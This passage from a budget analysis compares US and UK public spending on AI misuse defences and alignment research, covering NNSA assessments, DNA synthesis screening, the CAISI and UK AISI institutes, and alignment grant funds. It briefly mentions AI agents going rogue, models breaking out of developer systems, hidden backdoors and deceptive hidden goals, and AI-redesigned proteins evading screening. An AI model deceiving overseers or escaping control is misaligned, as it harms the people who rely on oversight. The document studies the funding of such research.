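The British total is just as broad. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) puts the government's investment at around £1.5 billion a year. The strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, whether they affect people, animals or plants. The figure does not separate out money for AI, and because it is rounded and dates from 2023, it is hard to compare with an American appropriation for FY2026.

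In June 2025 the British government also announced £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre at Weybridge in Surrey, the home of its main animal-disease laboratories. The money is for rebuilding facilities that deal with threats such as bird flu and foot-and-mouth disease. Construction will take years, so the £1 billion is a multi-year total and can't be added to the £1.5 billion. Like the American figures, both sums are general spending.

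### The nuclear agency's $37 million

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them. Its laboratories employ people who know what a weapon-maker would need to learn and who can handle classified information, so they are well placed to judge whether an AI model's output reveals too much.

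The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33* reports that the White House requested $37 million in FY2025 for the NNSA to assess AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The money would have paid largely for finding out how big the problem was, since there was little evidence of danger at the time. The newsletter describes experiments by RAND and OpenAI in which participants planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Neither experiment found that the model helped significantly. Critics replied that a determined attacker might remove the safety training that made some of the models refuse, and that OpenAI's statistical threshold was too strict.

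This $37 million request is easy to confuse with the $455 million for AI across the Department of Energy listed in the department's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024), and may well be part of it. Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, quote the White House's description of the larger sum, which includes tools for checking whether AI produces outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Most of the $455 million seems to be for building AI, for scientific computing and for training researchers, and would count as misuse defence only under a very broad definition.

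Congress probably did not provide the $37 million as new money. The best evidence is in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), the budget justification for the following year. It identifies Nuclear Threat Science as the sub-programme that leads the NNSA's work on how AI, particularly language models, changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

| $ million | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request |
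|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Science | 147.7 | 148.0 | 190.5 |
| All nuclear counterterrorism and incident response | 503.0 | 530.9 | 630.0 |
| All defence nuclear nonproliferation | 2,581.0 | 2,396.0 | 2,284.6 |

In the year when the $37 million should have arrived, Nuclear Threat Science grew by $0.3 million. The wider counterterrorism programme grew by $27.9 million, also less than $37 million, and $22.1 million of that went to the teams that respond to nuclear emergencies. The account as a whole shrank. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* puts the FY2025 request for it at $2.47 billion, so Congress gave about $74 million less than the president requested. This fits with Congress's use of a full-year continuing resolution, which leaves little room for new programmes.

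The NNSA still evidently spent some money on AI, which it could have found by cutting other work. Its FY2026 request would let it "maintain" a framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, which implies that the framework already exists. The justification includes no separate figure for this work.

The department attributes the $42.6 million increase requested for FY2026 to a new programme that would supply nuclear weapons expertise to military and intelligence planners. The increase is similar in size to the missing AI money, and some of it could still pay for work on AI, but the published figures don't show how much.

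The result is even weaker for biology. The 2024 request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the later justification describes planned evaluations of advanced models' radiological and nuclear knowledge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI institute, also does biological testing. A careful table would list the NNSA item as $37 million requested for FY2025, with no identifiable enacted amount, and would not count the whole request as biology spending.

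### How DNA synthesis screening works

A scientist who wants a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them, so they don't need a sample of the organism it comes from. This is very useful for medicine, but it also means that someone could try to obtain parts of a dangerous virus without going near an infected animal or a secure laboratory.

A DNA synthesis company first screens an order with software that compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. Very short pieces of DNA can match something dangerous by chance, but if the software ignores them, a buyer can order a harmful gene in small pieces and join them. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) initially set a minimum length of 200 nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA and RNA, and planned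 to reduce it to 50 in October 2026.

The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution they name exists, and whether they have a plausible reason for the order. An Ebola gene is an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory, but a request to ship one to a private flat should raise concern.

A suitably trained person then reviews the flagged order and may ask the customer what the DNA is for or contact their employer. Most flagged orders are legitimate. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and, in the United States, report it to the FBI.

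AI affects this process in two ways. A chatbot might help an inexperienced person work out what to order and what to do with it. Biological design tools, which are models trained on genetic or protein data, could help a skilled person make something worse than nature has produced. The Center for AI Safety treats these as separate risks and cites research by Epoch, which found that nearly all biological design tools were open source. No company controls access to an open-source tool, so nobody can refuse a dangerous request. But the user still needs physical DNA, and a screening company may be the first outsider with a chance to notice the danger.

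The second problem is that design tools can help people evade sequence checks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that their sequences looked different but their function might survive. Screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would be dangerous. Still, the study gives good reason to think that somebody will have to keep paying for updates.

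### Who pays for screening

DNA synthesis companies pay for most of the screening themselves, and they can pass the cost on to their customers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that claims to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science both offer free screening software that relies on philanthropic support.

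Companies rarely publish what screening costs them. Checking a sequence by computer is cheap, so most of the cost is probably staff time spent reviewing flagged orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each review takes a scientist an hour, at $100 an hour. Reviews then cost $100,000 a year, or $1 per order. If a stricter rule on sequence length raised the share of flagged orders to 5%, the cost would rise to $5 per order. A government can therefore make screening much more expensive for companies by changing the length rule, without spending anything itself.

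Public spending on screening is small and difficult to find. ASPR wrote the health department's voluntary guidance for DNA companies, but its $3.69 billion operating plan has no line that mentions screening. The agency's running costs presumably include the salaries of the officials who wrote the guidance. Governments also pay for screening indirectly, since many scientists buy DNA with public grants.

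### The rules, and what they do to the comparison

The American screening rules were unsettled at the end of 2025. The 2024 framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that declared they were screening. A company with only private customers could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In July *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for enforcement to replace the companies' own declarations, and for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. Sharing this information would address the problem that a buyer refused by one company can try another.

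Congress had not made screening compulsory for everyone by then either. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, would have required the health department to write binding rules, but it expired when that Congress ended.

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks DNA synthesis companies and their customers to follow good screening practice, but there are no legal penalties for those who don't. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

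None of the American or British measures sets aside a substantial fund for screening, and an executive order can't appropriate money. Mandatory rules would require some public money for standards, inspectors and test orders that check whether companies catch dangerous sequences, but the companies would still do the daily screening.

A government can require DNA companies to pay for screening themselves, so its budget is a poor guide to how seriously it takes biological threats. Suppose one country gives its DNA companies $20 million a year to screen every order, while another legally requires its companies to spend the same amount of their own money. Both countries get equal protection, but a table of public spending would show $20 million for the first and almost nothing for the second. If the second country also had a $10 million alignment programme, it would appear to care only about loss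 of control.

Screening therefore makes the measured gap smaller, because it defends against misuse but adds little to recorded government spending on misuse defences. Comparisons should list screening rules next to the budget figures, with the private cost where someone has estimated it, and keep that cost out of the public total. Any rules that make AI developers pay for their own safety research need the same treatment, because that private spending is also missing from the alignment figures.

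## How much do the government AI institutes receive, and which risks do they work on?

The US government's AI institute, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year from Congress. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, has had a budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound). Loss of control probably accounts for very little of CAISI's work and between a quarter and a half of UK AISI's, but these shares are rough estimates.

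### What CAISI receives now

CAISI is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in FY2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million. That includes $5 million from a $10 million loan by the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. The loan covers FY2025 and FY2026, and IFP counts half of it in each year.

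The loan predates CAISI's current name and mandate. It was for a narrower job, testing models for dangerous capabilities and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. IFP includes it because that work overlaps with CAISI's present tasks. Including it is reasonable when estimating what CAISI could spend. But if CAISI has to repay the loan from later appropriations, adding up its budgets over several years would count some of the money twice. The better figure for what Congress provided is $10 million.

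| CAISI funding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 and FY2025 | $10m a year | Received |
| FY2026 | Up to $10m | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10m over FY2025 and FY2026 | Loan |
| FY2027 | $27m or $28m | Requested |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year | Proposed authorization |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | Proposed, then withdrawn |

### Where the $55 million comes from

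Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole, not to CAISI alone. It provided "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI. Both figures come from the statement that accompanied the FY2026 spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

Of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, $10 million is for CAISI, as a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) correctly states. Readers could easily mistake the larger sum for CAISI's, because the two figures appear close together and CAISI is the best-known part of NIST's AI work. The $55 million also covers work that has little to do with testing advanced models, such as general research on how to measure AI systems.

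A second, smaller error is on ARI's website, which describes the FY2026 bill as providing "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI work. Under the statement, NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but it could spend less than $10 million on CAISI.

Using the wrong figure would make CAISI look five and a half times as big as it is. CAISI would appear to be more than 60% of the size of UK AISI, when it is about 11%.

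### The FY2027 request

The president's budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), slides from NIST's budget and planning offices. IFP puts the same request at $27 million.

The explanation seems to be in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The president requested $17 million more for NIST's AI work overall. Of this, $16.053 million would expand CAISI and the other $0.947 million is for "adjustments" to existing funding. Adding only the expansion to CAISI's $11 million gives about $27 million, while adding the full $17 million gives $28 million.

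Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in FY2026, but NIST calculates its requested increase from a base of $11 million. NIST also puts all its AI work that year at $56 million, which is $1 million above the minimum. The source of the extra million is unclear. A comparison with the FY2026 appropriation should use $10 million, and a calculation of the requested increase should use NIST's $11 million.

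The committee divides the expansion into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including the national security threats they pose, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of advanced models. The $11 million is separate from CAISI's existing budget, which is the same size. Treating the two as the same money would give a mistaken total of $16 million for CAISI.

The president wanted to increase NIST's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 posts, while shrinking most of the agency. NIST's total funding would fall 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress added for particular recipients. Funding for quantum research and biotechnology would also fall.

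Congress had not enacted any of this by early December 2026. The House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills by late November and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) by the law firm Akin. A continuing resolution kept most funding near FY2026 levels until December 11. The White House was already preparing for another, to last until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

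At $10 million a year, CAISI would get about $5 million for the first half of FY2027. IFP's schedule for the loan ends with FY2026. So unless CAISI had loan money left over or found another source, it probably entered FY2027 with less to spend than the year before, although the president had asked for more than twice as much.

### Proposals to make CAISI permanent

The executive branch created CAISI, so a later administration could close it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to prevent that. He announced a forthcoming Great American AI Act at a hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced his bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

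That bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, which is less than the president requested for FY2027. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount in committee, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

The $100 million is a proposal with some support in both parties. Even if Congress passed it, CAISI's funding would still depend on each year's appropriation.

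### What a larger CAISI would cost

IFP estimated CAISI's needs by listing the tasks the administration has given it, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and pricing the staff for each. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, check foreign models for hidden flaws and write simple standards. An "equipped" CAISI could do everything on the list for up to $84 million.

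| Equipped CAISI | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Running tests and tracking AI progress | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32m |
| Total | Up to $84m |

The $32 million is the total minus the four priced tasks. Most of the estimate is for staff. IFP assumes each staff member costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other support, and adds 10% for further overheads. It then adds 10% of that sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing. That comes to about $454,000 per person, so $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and $26 million for about 57.

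The president's request implies a very similar figure, as its $16.053 million expansion would add 34 posts, at about $472,000 each. At roughly that cost per head, CAISI could employ only about 22 people on $10 million.

So the estimated cost per person looks sound. The number of people CAISI needs is more debatable, because it depends on how much of the Action Plan CAISI should carry out. IFP notes that the plan's recommended tasks aren't legally binding. The estimate includes work such as setting international standards, which a government worried mainly about dangerous models could postpone. IFP also supported more NIST funding before it made the estimate, having signed the ARI letter asking Congress for it.

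Even $84 million may be too low. IFP points out that the White House prepared its request before two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own. IFP also thinks that work on tests for hidden backdoors could use many more staff, because building them is still an open research problem. IFP kept its staffing estimates for this work conservative because people outside government can do much of it.

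### UK AISI's budget

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. These figures are consistent only if the £240 million covers several years. It matches £60 million a year for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, with the £66 million as the budget for 2025/26. All these amounts are planned, so actual spending could differ.

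On that plan, the institute's budget would have fallen by 9% after 2025/26, even before inflation. The government changed the plan in its October 2026 Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for UK AISI. It is unclear how many years that covers, so it can't yet be added to the £60 million. The new money equals half of the whole £240 million settlement.

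The same Budget included several other items for AI security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from the British technology industry's trade association, lists the first four below, which total £415 million. The last comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

| October 2026 Budget | Amount | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Misuse and natural outbreaks |
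| UK AISI | £120m | Both |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Cyberattacks of any kind |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Cyberattacks of any kind |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Loss of control |

The £165 million includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Some reports mention the £100 million separately, so adding the two figures would count the lab twice. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, which, like the credits in DARPA's competition, doesn't count as public money.

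HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the whole package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Only the £40 million unit, whose job is to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue, is plainly about loss of control. The unit deals with failures after they happen, so its work isn't alignment research, but its funding shows that an institute's budget can leave out money a government spends on the same risk elsewhere.

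### How the two institutes compare

Estimates of the funding gap between UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, vary with the budgets people use. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISI's $10 million as about an eighth of the British budget.

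The £66 million budget is about 5.9 times IFP's $15 million, and £60 million is about eight times $10 million. Both ratios are defensible. Comparing £66 million with $10 million gives nearly nine, but that mixes a British budget for one year with an American one for another. This is an easy mistake to make, and it raises the ratio by almost half from 5.9.

IFP also claims that if the United States spent the same fraction of its total government budget on its institute as the UK does, it would spend $850 million a year. That figure depends on what counts as the total government budget, as the table shows for a £66 million institute. The national totals are round figures for about 2025.

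| UK total | US total | Equivalent US budget |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending, £1.35tn | Federal spending, $7tn | $340m |
| All public spending, £1.35tn | Federal, state and local spending, $11tn | $540m |
| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £520bn | Federal spending, $7tn | $890m |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. Britain's £1.35 trillion includes spending on schools, police and local councils, which American states and cities largely pay for, so the US total should include state and local spending too.

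Only the bottom row comes near $850 million, and using £60 million instead of £66 million would lower it to about $810 million. But that row compares unlike totals, because the British one leaves out state pensions, most benefits and interest on the national debt, while the American one includes their equivalents. IFP may have reached $850 million some other way, but $540 million looks like a better estimate. That is still 54 times what Congress gave CAISI.

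It is also fair to object to scaling by total spending, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The United States doesn't need a bigger institute just because its government spends more overall. A better reason for it to spend more is that most of the leading AI companies are American. Staff costs matter too, since CAISI has to compete with those companies for researchers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that this made recruitment difficult and that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

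### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up a similar body, usually with less money:

- **Canada, November 2024.** The government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute, after promising C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget. Its initials are also CAISI, so a search for the American institute's funding can turn up Canadian figures.
- **European Union, 2024.** The European Commission set up the AI Office, which is partly a regulator and enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The code of practice it oversaw in 2025 names loss of control as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
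- **Japan, February 2024.** The government placed its AI Safety Institute inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency.
- **South Korea, November 2024.** The AI Safety Institute opened within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory.
- **Singapore, May 2024.** The government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre's S$50 million in funding dates from 2022, so it wasn't originally money for an AI institute.
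- **Australia, November 2025.** The government announced an AI Safety Institute to open in early 2026, with A$29.9 million.

Canada's institute receives an average of C$10 million a year, less than the American CAISI. When an institute is part of a larger body, its budget is hard to separate from that body's.

### Why the institutes changed their names

Both institutes began in 2023 with "AI Safety Institute" in their names, and both have since dropped "safety".

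The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress misuse, though it promised that the work would stay the same. The initials didn't change, which makes the institute's budget easier to search for but the new emphasis easy to miss.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reports that officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. According to IFP, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also turned the institute's mandate more towards national security and foreign AI. Obernolte, who supports the institute, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Transformer's sources likewise say its testing and research have continued much as they did under President Biden.

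The US institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name doesn't imply that the institute will work on loss of control. Much of the writing about "superintelligence" concerns that risk, but researchers usually use the word for AI far more capable than people. All the budget documents up to the summer use the earlier name, CAISI, so a search for the institute's funding needs to include both names.

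The name changes are weak evidence of what staff do every day, but better evidence of what each government wants to be seen funding. Both governments shifted their public emphasis away from loss of control, the British towards misuse and the American towards competition and standards.

### How CAISI's work divides between the risks

CAISI's published purposes hardly mention loss of control. Gates and Szakal list four things the FY2027 request would pay for:

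- testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity threats
- testing them for chemical and biological threats
- analysing advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities
- assessing the state of AI progress

The first two are mainly about misuse. The other two are mostly about competition with China and keeping officials informed, which count as neither misuse defence nor alignment research.

If each purpose took a quarter of CAISI's budget, misuse would get half and loss of control nothing. But cybersecurity tests also show whether an AI system could break out of the computers its developers keep it on. If half of the cybersecurity work counted towards loss of control, loss of control would get an eighth of the budget. It would therefore receive up to $1.25 million of the FY2026 appropriation, or up to $3.5 million of the FY2027 request. The equal split is a guess, so these figures give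 only a sense of scale.

Similarly, the task that includes research on interpretability and AI control is the smallest of the four that IFP prices, at $3.5 million out of $52 million, or 7%. The $3.5 million also covers recruitment and events to attract talent, so the research itself would cost less.

However, an eighth could be too low. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led research on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI may have only a few dozen staff, so one senior person can influence much of its work, and he could be studying loss of control under a heading such as "vulnerabilities".

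The best way to find out how CAISI divides its work between risks would be to count how much of what it publishes is about each one. This became much harder in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI went on testing models internally. It still wasn't publishing in November, when ABC News reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

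CAISI's earlier publications are a poor guide to its current work. One of the best known compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American models and considered the implications for national security. It fits CAISI's stated purposes well, but it is a single report, and CAISI may find it easier to publish criticism of a Chinese model than the weaknesses of an American company's unreleased model.

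CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director, which could affect its priorities as much as its budget does. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

### How UK AISI's work divides

UK AISI does a lot of work on loss of control, although its name and official announcements emphasise misuse. In the research agenda it published in 2025, four areas are mainly about misuse (cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, crime, and the safeguards that stop models from helping with any of these) and three are about loss of control (autonomous systems, AI control and alignment). The institute also studies how AI influences people and how society copes with it, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

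If the seven areas all cost the same, loss of control would get three-sevenths of the money, or about 43%. But their costs surely differ. Tests for biological weapons need specialists and secure facilities, which could make the misuse side more expensive. Loss of control's share could also be higher than 43%, because UK AISI pays outside researchers to work on alignment and some of its hacking tests are as useful for judging loss of control as misuse. A range of 25% to 50% allows for both possibilities. On a £66 million budget, that is £16.5 million to £33 million a year.

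The publicly visible part of UK AISI's testing leans towards misuse. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Many of these are presumably ways for a user to get past a model's safeguards. However, companies have a reason to publish such findings once they have fixed the flaws, and alignment research doesn't usually produce a flaw that a company can fix before a launch. So the published vulnerabilities probably make UK AISI look more focused on misuse than it is.

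The extra £120 million could raise or lower the share of UK AISI's budget that goes to loss of control. If all of it went to cyber and biological testing, that share would fall even if spending on loss of control stayed the same. The government's new unit for rogue agents could also lower the share by taking over some work on autonomous systems that the institute would otherwise have done.

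## How much public money goes to alignment research grants?

Britain and Canada together spend very roughly £13 million to £34 million a year on alignment research grants. Most of that comes from one British programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million to spend over several years. The Alignment Project has £27 million, but companies and charities gave part of it, and the published figures don't show how much came from governments. The United States announced a programme called AI Forge in June 2026 without giving a budget.

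### What the Alignment Project funds

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the support as grants of up to £1 million, free cloud computing, and venture capital for companies with a product or service to sell. The smallest grants are £50,000.

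The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. If the 60 projects used all of it, they received an average of £450,000 each.

*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for applications, has two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to (the AI control problem), and how to design systems that don't try to.

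In one winning project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals.

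The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Part of their project is about memory. Designers can make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee, so there may be ways of controlling AI that economists have never had reason to consider.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training can produce many different models, and it is hard to predict which one current optimisers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to estimate how likely training is to produce a misaligned model, and steer training towards a better one.

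If grants are coded by stated purpose, the whole fund counts as alignment research. The government treats it the same way. Answering a question in Parliament about preparing for loss of control, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cited the fund (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Classifying the projects by the work done gives nearly the same result, though some cases are doubtful. For example, a more predictable optimiser would be useful to anyone who trains a model. One of the fund's Canadian projects develops statistics for failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, and its examples include jailbreaks, which are a misuse problem. But the fund has no theme devoted to misuse, so it is still the clearest example of public alignment funding in either country.

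### How much of the £27 million is public?

Five public bodies support the fund: UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation (the main British research funder), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research), and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. The private supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences and several smaller charities and investment funds. The AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, lists them all but gives no amounts.

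Only two cash contributions have published amounts. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada promised up to C$1 million, or about £0.5 million assuming C$1.85 to the pound.

| | July 2025 | Added by February 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fund | £15.0m | £12.0m | £27.0m |
| Known private money | None | £5.6m | £5.6m |
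| Known public money | £0.5m | None | £0.5m |
| Unknown | £14.5m | £6.4m | £20.9m |

The public share is therefore between £0.5 million and £21.4 million, or 2% to 79% of the fund. Both extremes are unlikely, since the share would be that low only if UK AISI put nothing into its own fund, and that high only if Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and every other private supporter except OpenAI gave no cash.

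AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the £27 million includes them, the upper limit on government funding falls to £16.4 million. The credits are probably extra, though. A notice to Canadian applicants from CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a charity that distributes Canada's share, lists them "in addition" to the fund's £15 million. The institute also told applicants that it had £15 million for successful proposals, which sounds like cash.

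Some of the £27 million may not be grants. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. The investors are private, so if the total includes any of this investment, less of it is public money.

A reasonable guess is that governments provided about half of the unknown amount, which would put their share at around £11 million. No published evidence makes a half more likely than a third or two-thirds. A list of the 60 grants and their funders would settle the question. The organisers probably have one, because each grant agreement is between the recipient's institution and the funder.

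OpenAI's contribution, at least, probably isn't counted in the government's accounts. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the money. OpenAI said that its gift would not influence which projects the institute chose, but would allow the fund to support more of those that had passed review. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, so the fund might have supported 48 without it.

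Judging by the rules, UK AISI probably wanted to pay its share of the Alignment Project from its 2025/26 budget. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects under the fund as a whole could last up to two years. It planned to choose the winners in November 2025 and have them start within about two weeks, so a four-month project would finish around the end of March, when the British financial year ends. If the money did come from that budget, it is already part of the roughly £66 million that the institute had that year, and adding the Alignment Project to the institute's budget would count it twice.

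### What happened to the second round

The second round almost certainly did not open in 2026. In February, the government and the AI Security Institute both promised it for that summer, and in March the institute's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications would reopen in the summer. By mid-August, a new notice on the fund's website described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" but said that the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes.

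The notice gives no reason, but the first round may have used up the money. In February, the government described the £27 million as "available", and in March Narayan told Parliament that the fund was distributing "up to" that amount. According to the website, the first round has now awarded over £27 million. If that is right, a second round would have needed new money. The £120 million that UK AISI received in the October 2026 Budget could pay for one, but the Budget summaries don't mention the fund.

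The fund has made one round of awards, for projects that may run for up to two years, and has no confirmed successor, so the £27 million shouldn't be listed as an annual figure.

### UK AISI's other grants

UK AISI has run two smaller grant schemes, and neither is mainly about alignment.

The first programme, the Systemic AI Safety grants, came out of an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 projects, chosen from over 300 applications, with up to £200,000 each. The awards total at most £4 million, and less if any project received less than the full amount, though people sometimes give £4 million as the actual total.

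These grants are for protecting the parts of society that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport. A typical problem might be many banks relying on similar AI systems that all make the same mistake on the same day. That could happen without anyone misusing the AI or the AI escaping anyone's control. The grants fit only the wide level on the right-hand side, as public research on reliable AI. Some of the 20 projects may be closer to alignment than the scheme's description suggests, but even if a quarter of the money were for alignment, that would be at most £1 million.

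The Challenge Fund is harder to classify. The UK government announced it in March 2025, three weeks after the institute changed its name, in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund has £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, which would pay for between 25 and 100 projects.

The announcement refers to four challenges but doesn't list them clearly. They seem to be misuse, damage to critical systems such as energy grids, human oversight of AI, and alignment. The last two count as alignment research under the definition used here. If each challenge received a quarter of the money, £2.5 million would go to alignment research, £1.25 million to misuse defence and £1.25 million to neither.

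The real division could be quite different, because applicants proposed their own topics and the AI Security Institute says on its *Grants* page that it welcomes ideas outside the priority areas. A fair range for alignment seems to be a quarter to three-quarters of the fund, or £1.25 million to £3.75 million. But the government's announcement opens with critical systems and misuse, and describes the fund as a way to "strengthen UK defences", so classifying the fund by its stated purpose could easily put all £5 million under misuse.

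The institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both schemes to try the Alignment Project, so the same research idea could have counted as "systemic safety" or "AI security" one year and alignment the next.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI, announced in 2024, is the largest public programme in Britain that could count as alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts its funding at £59 million, about four times what the Alignment Project had at launch.

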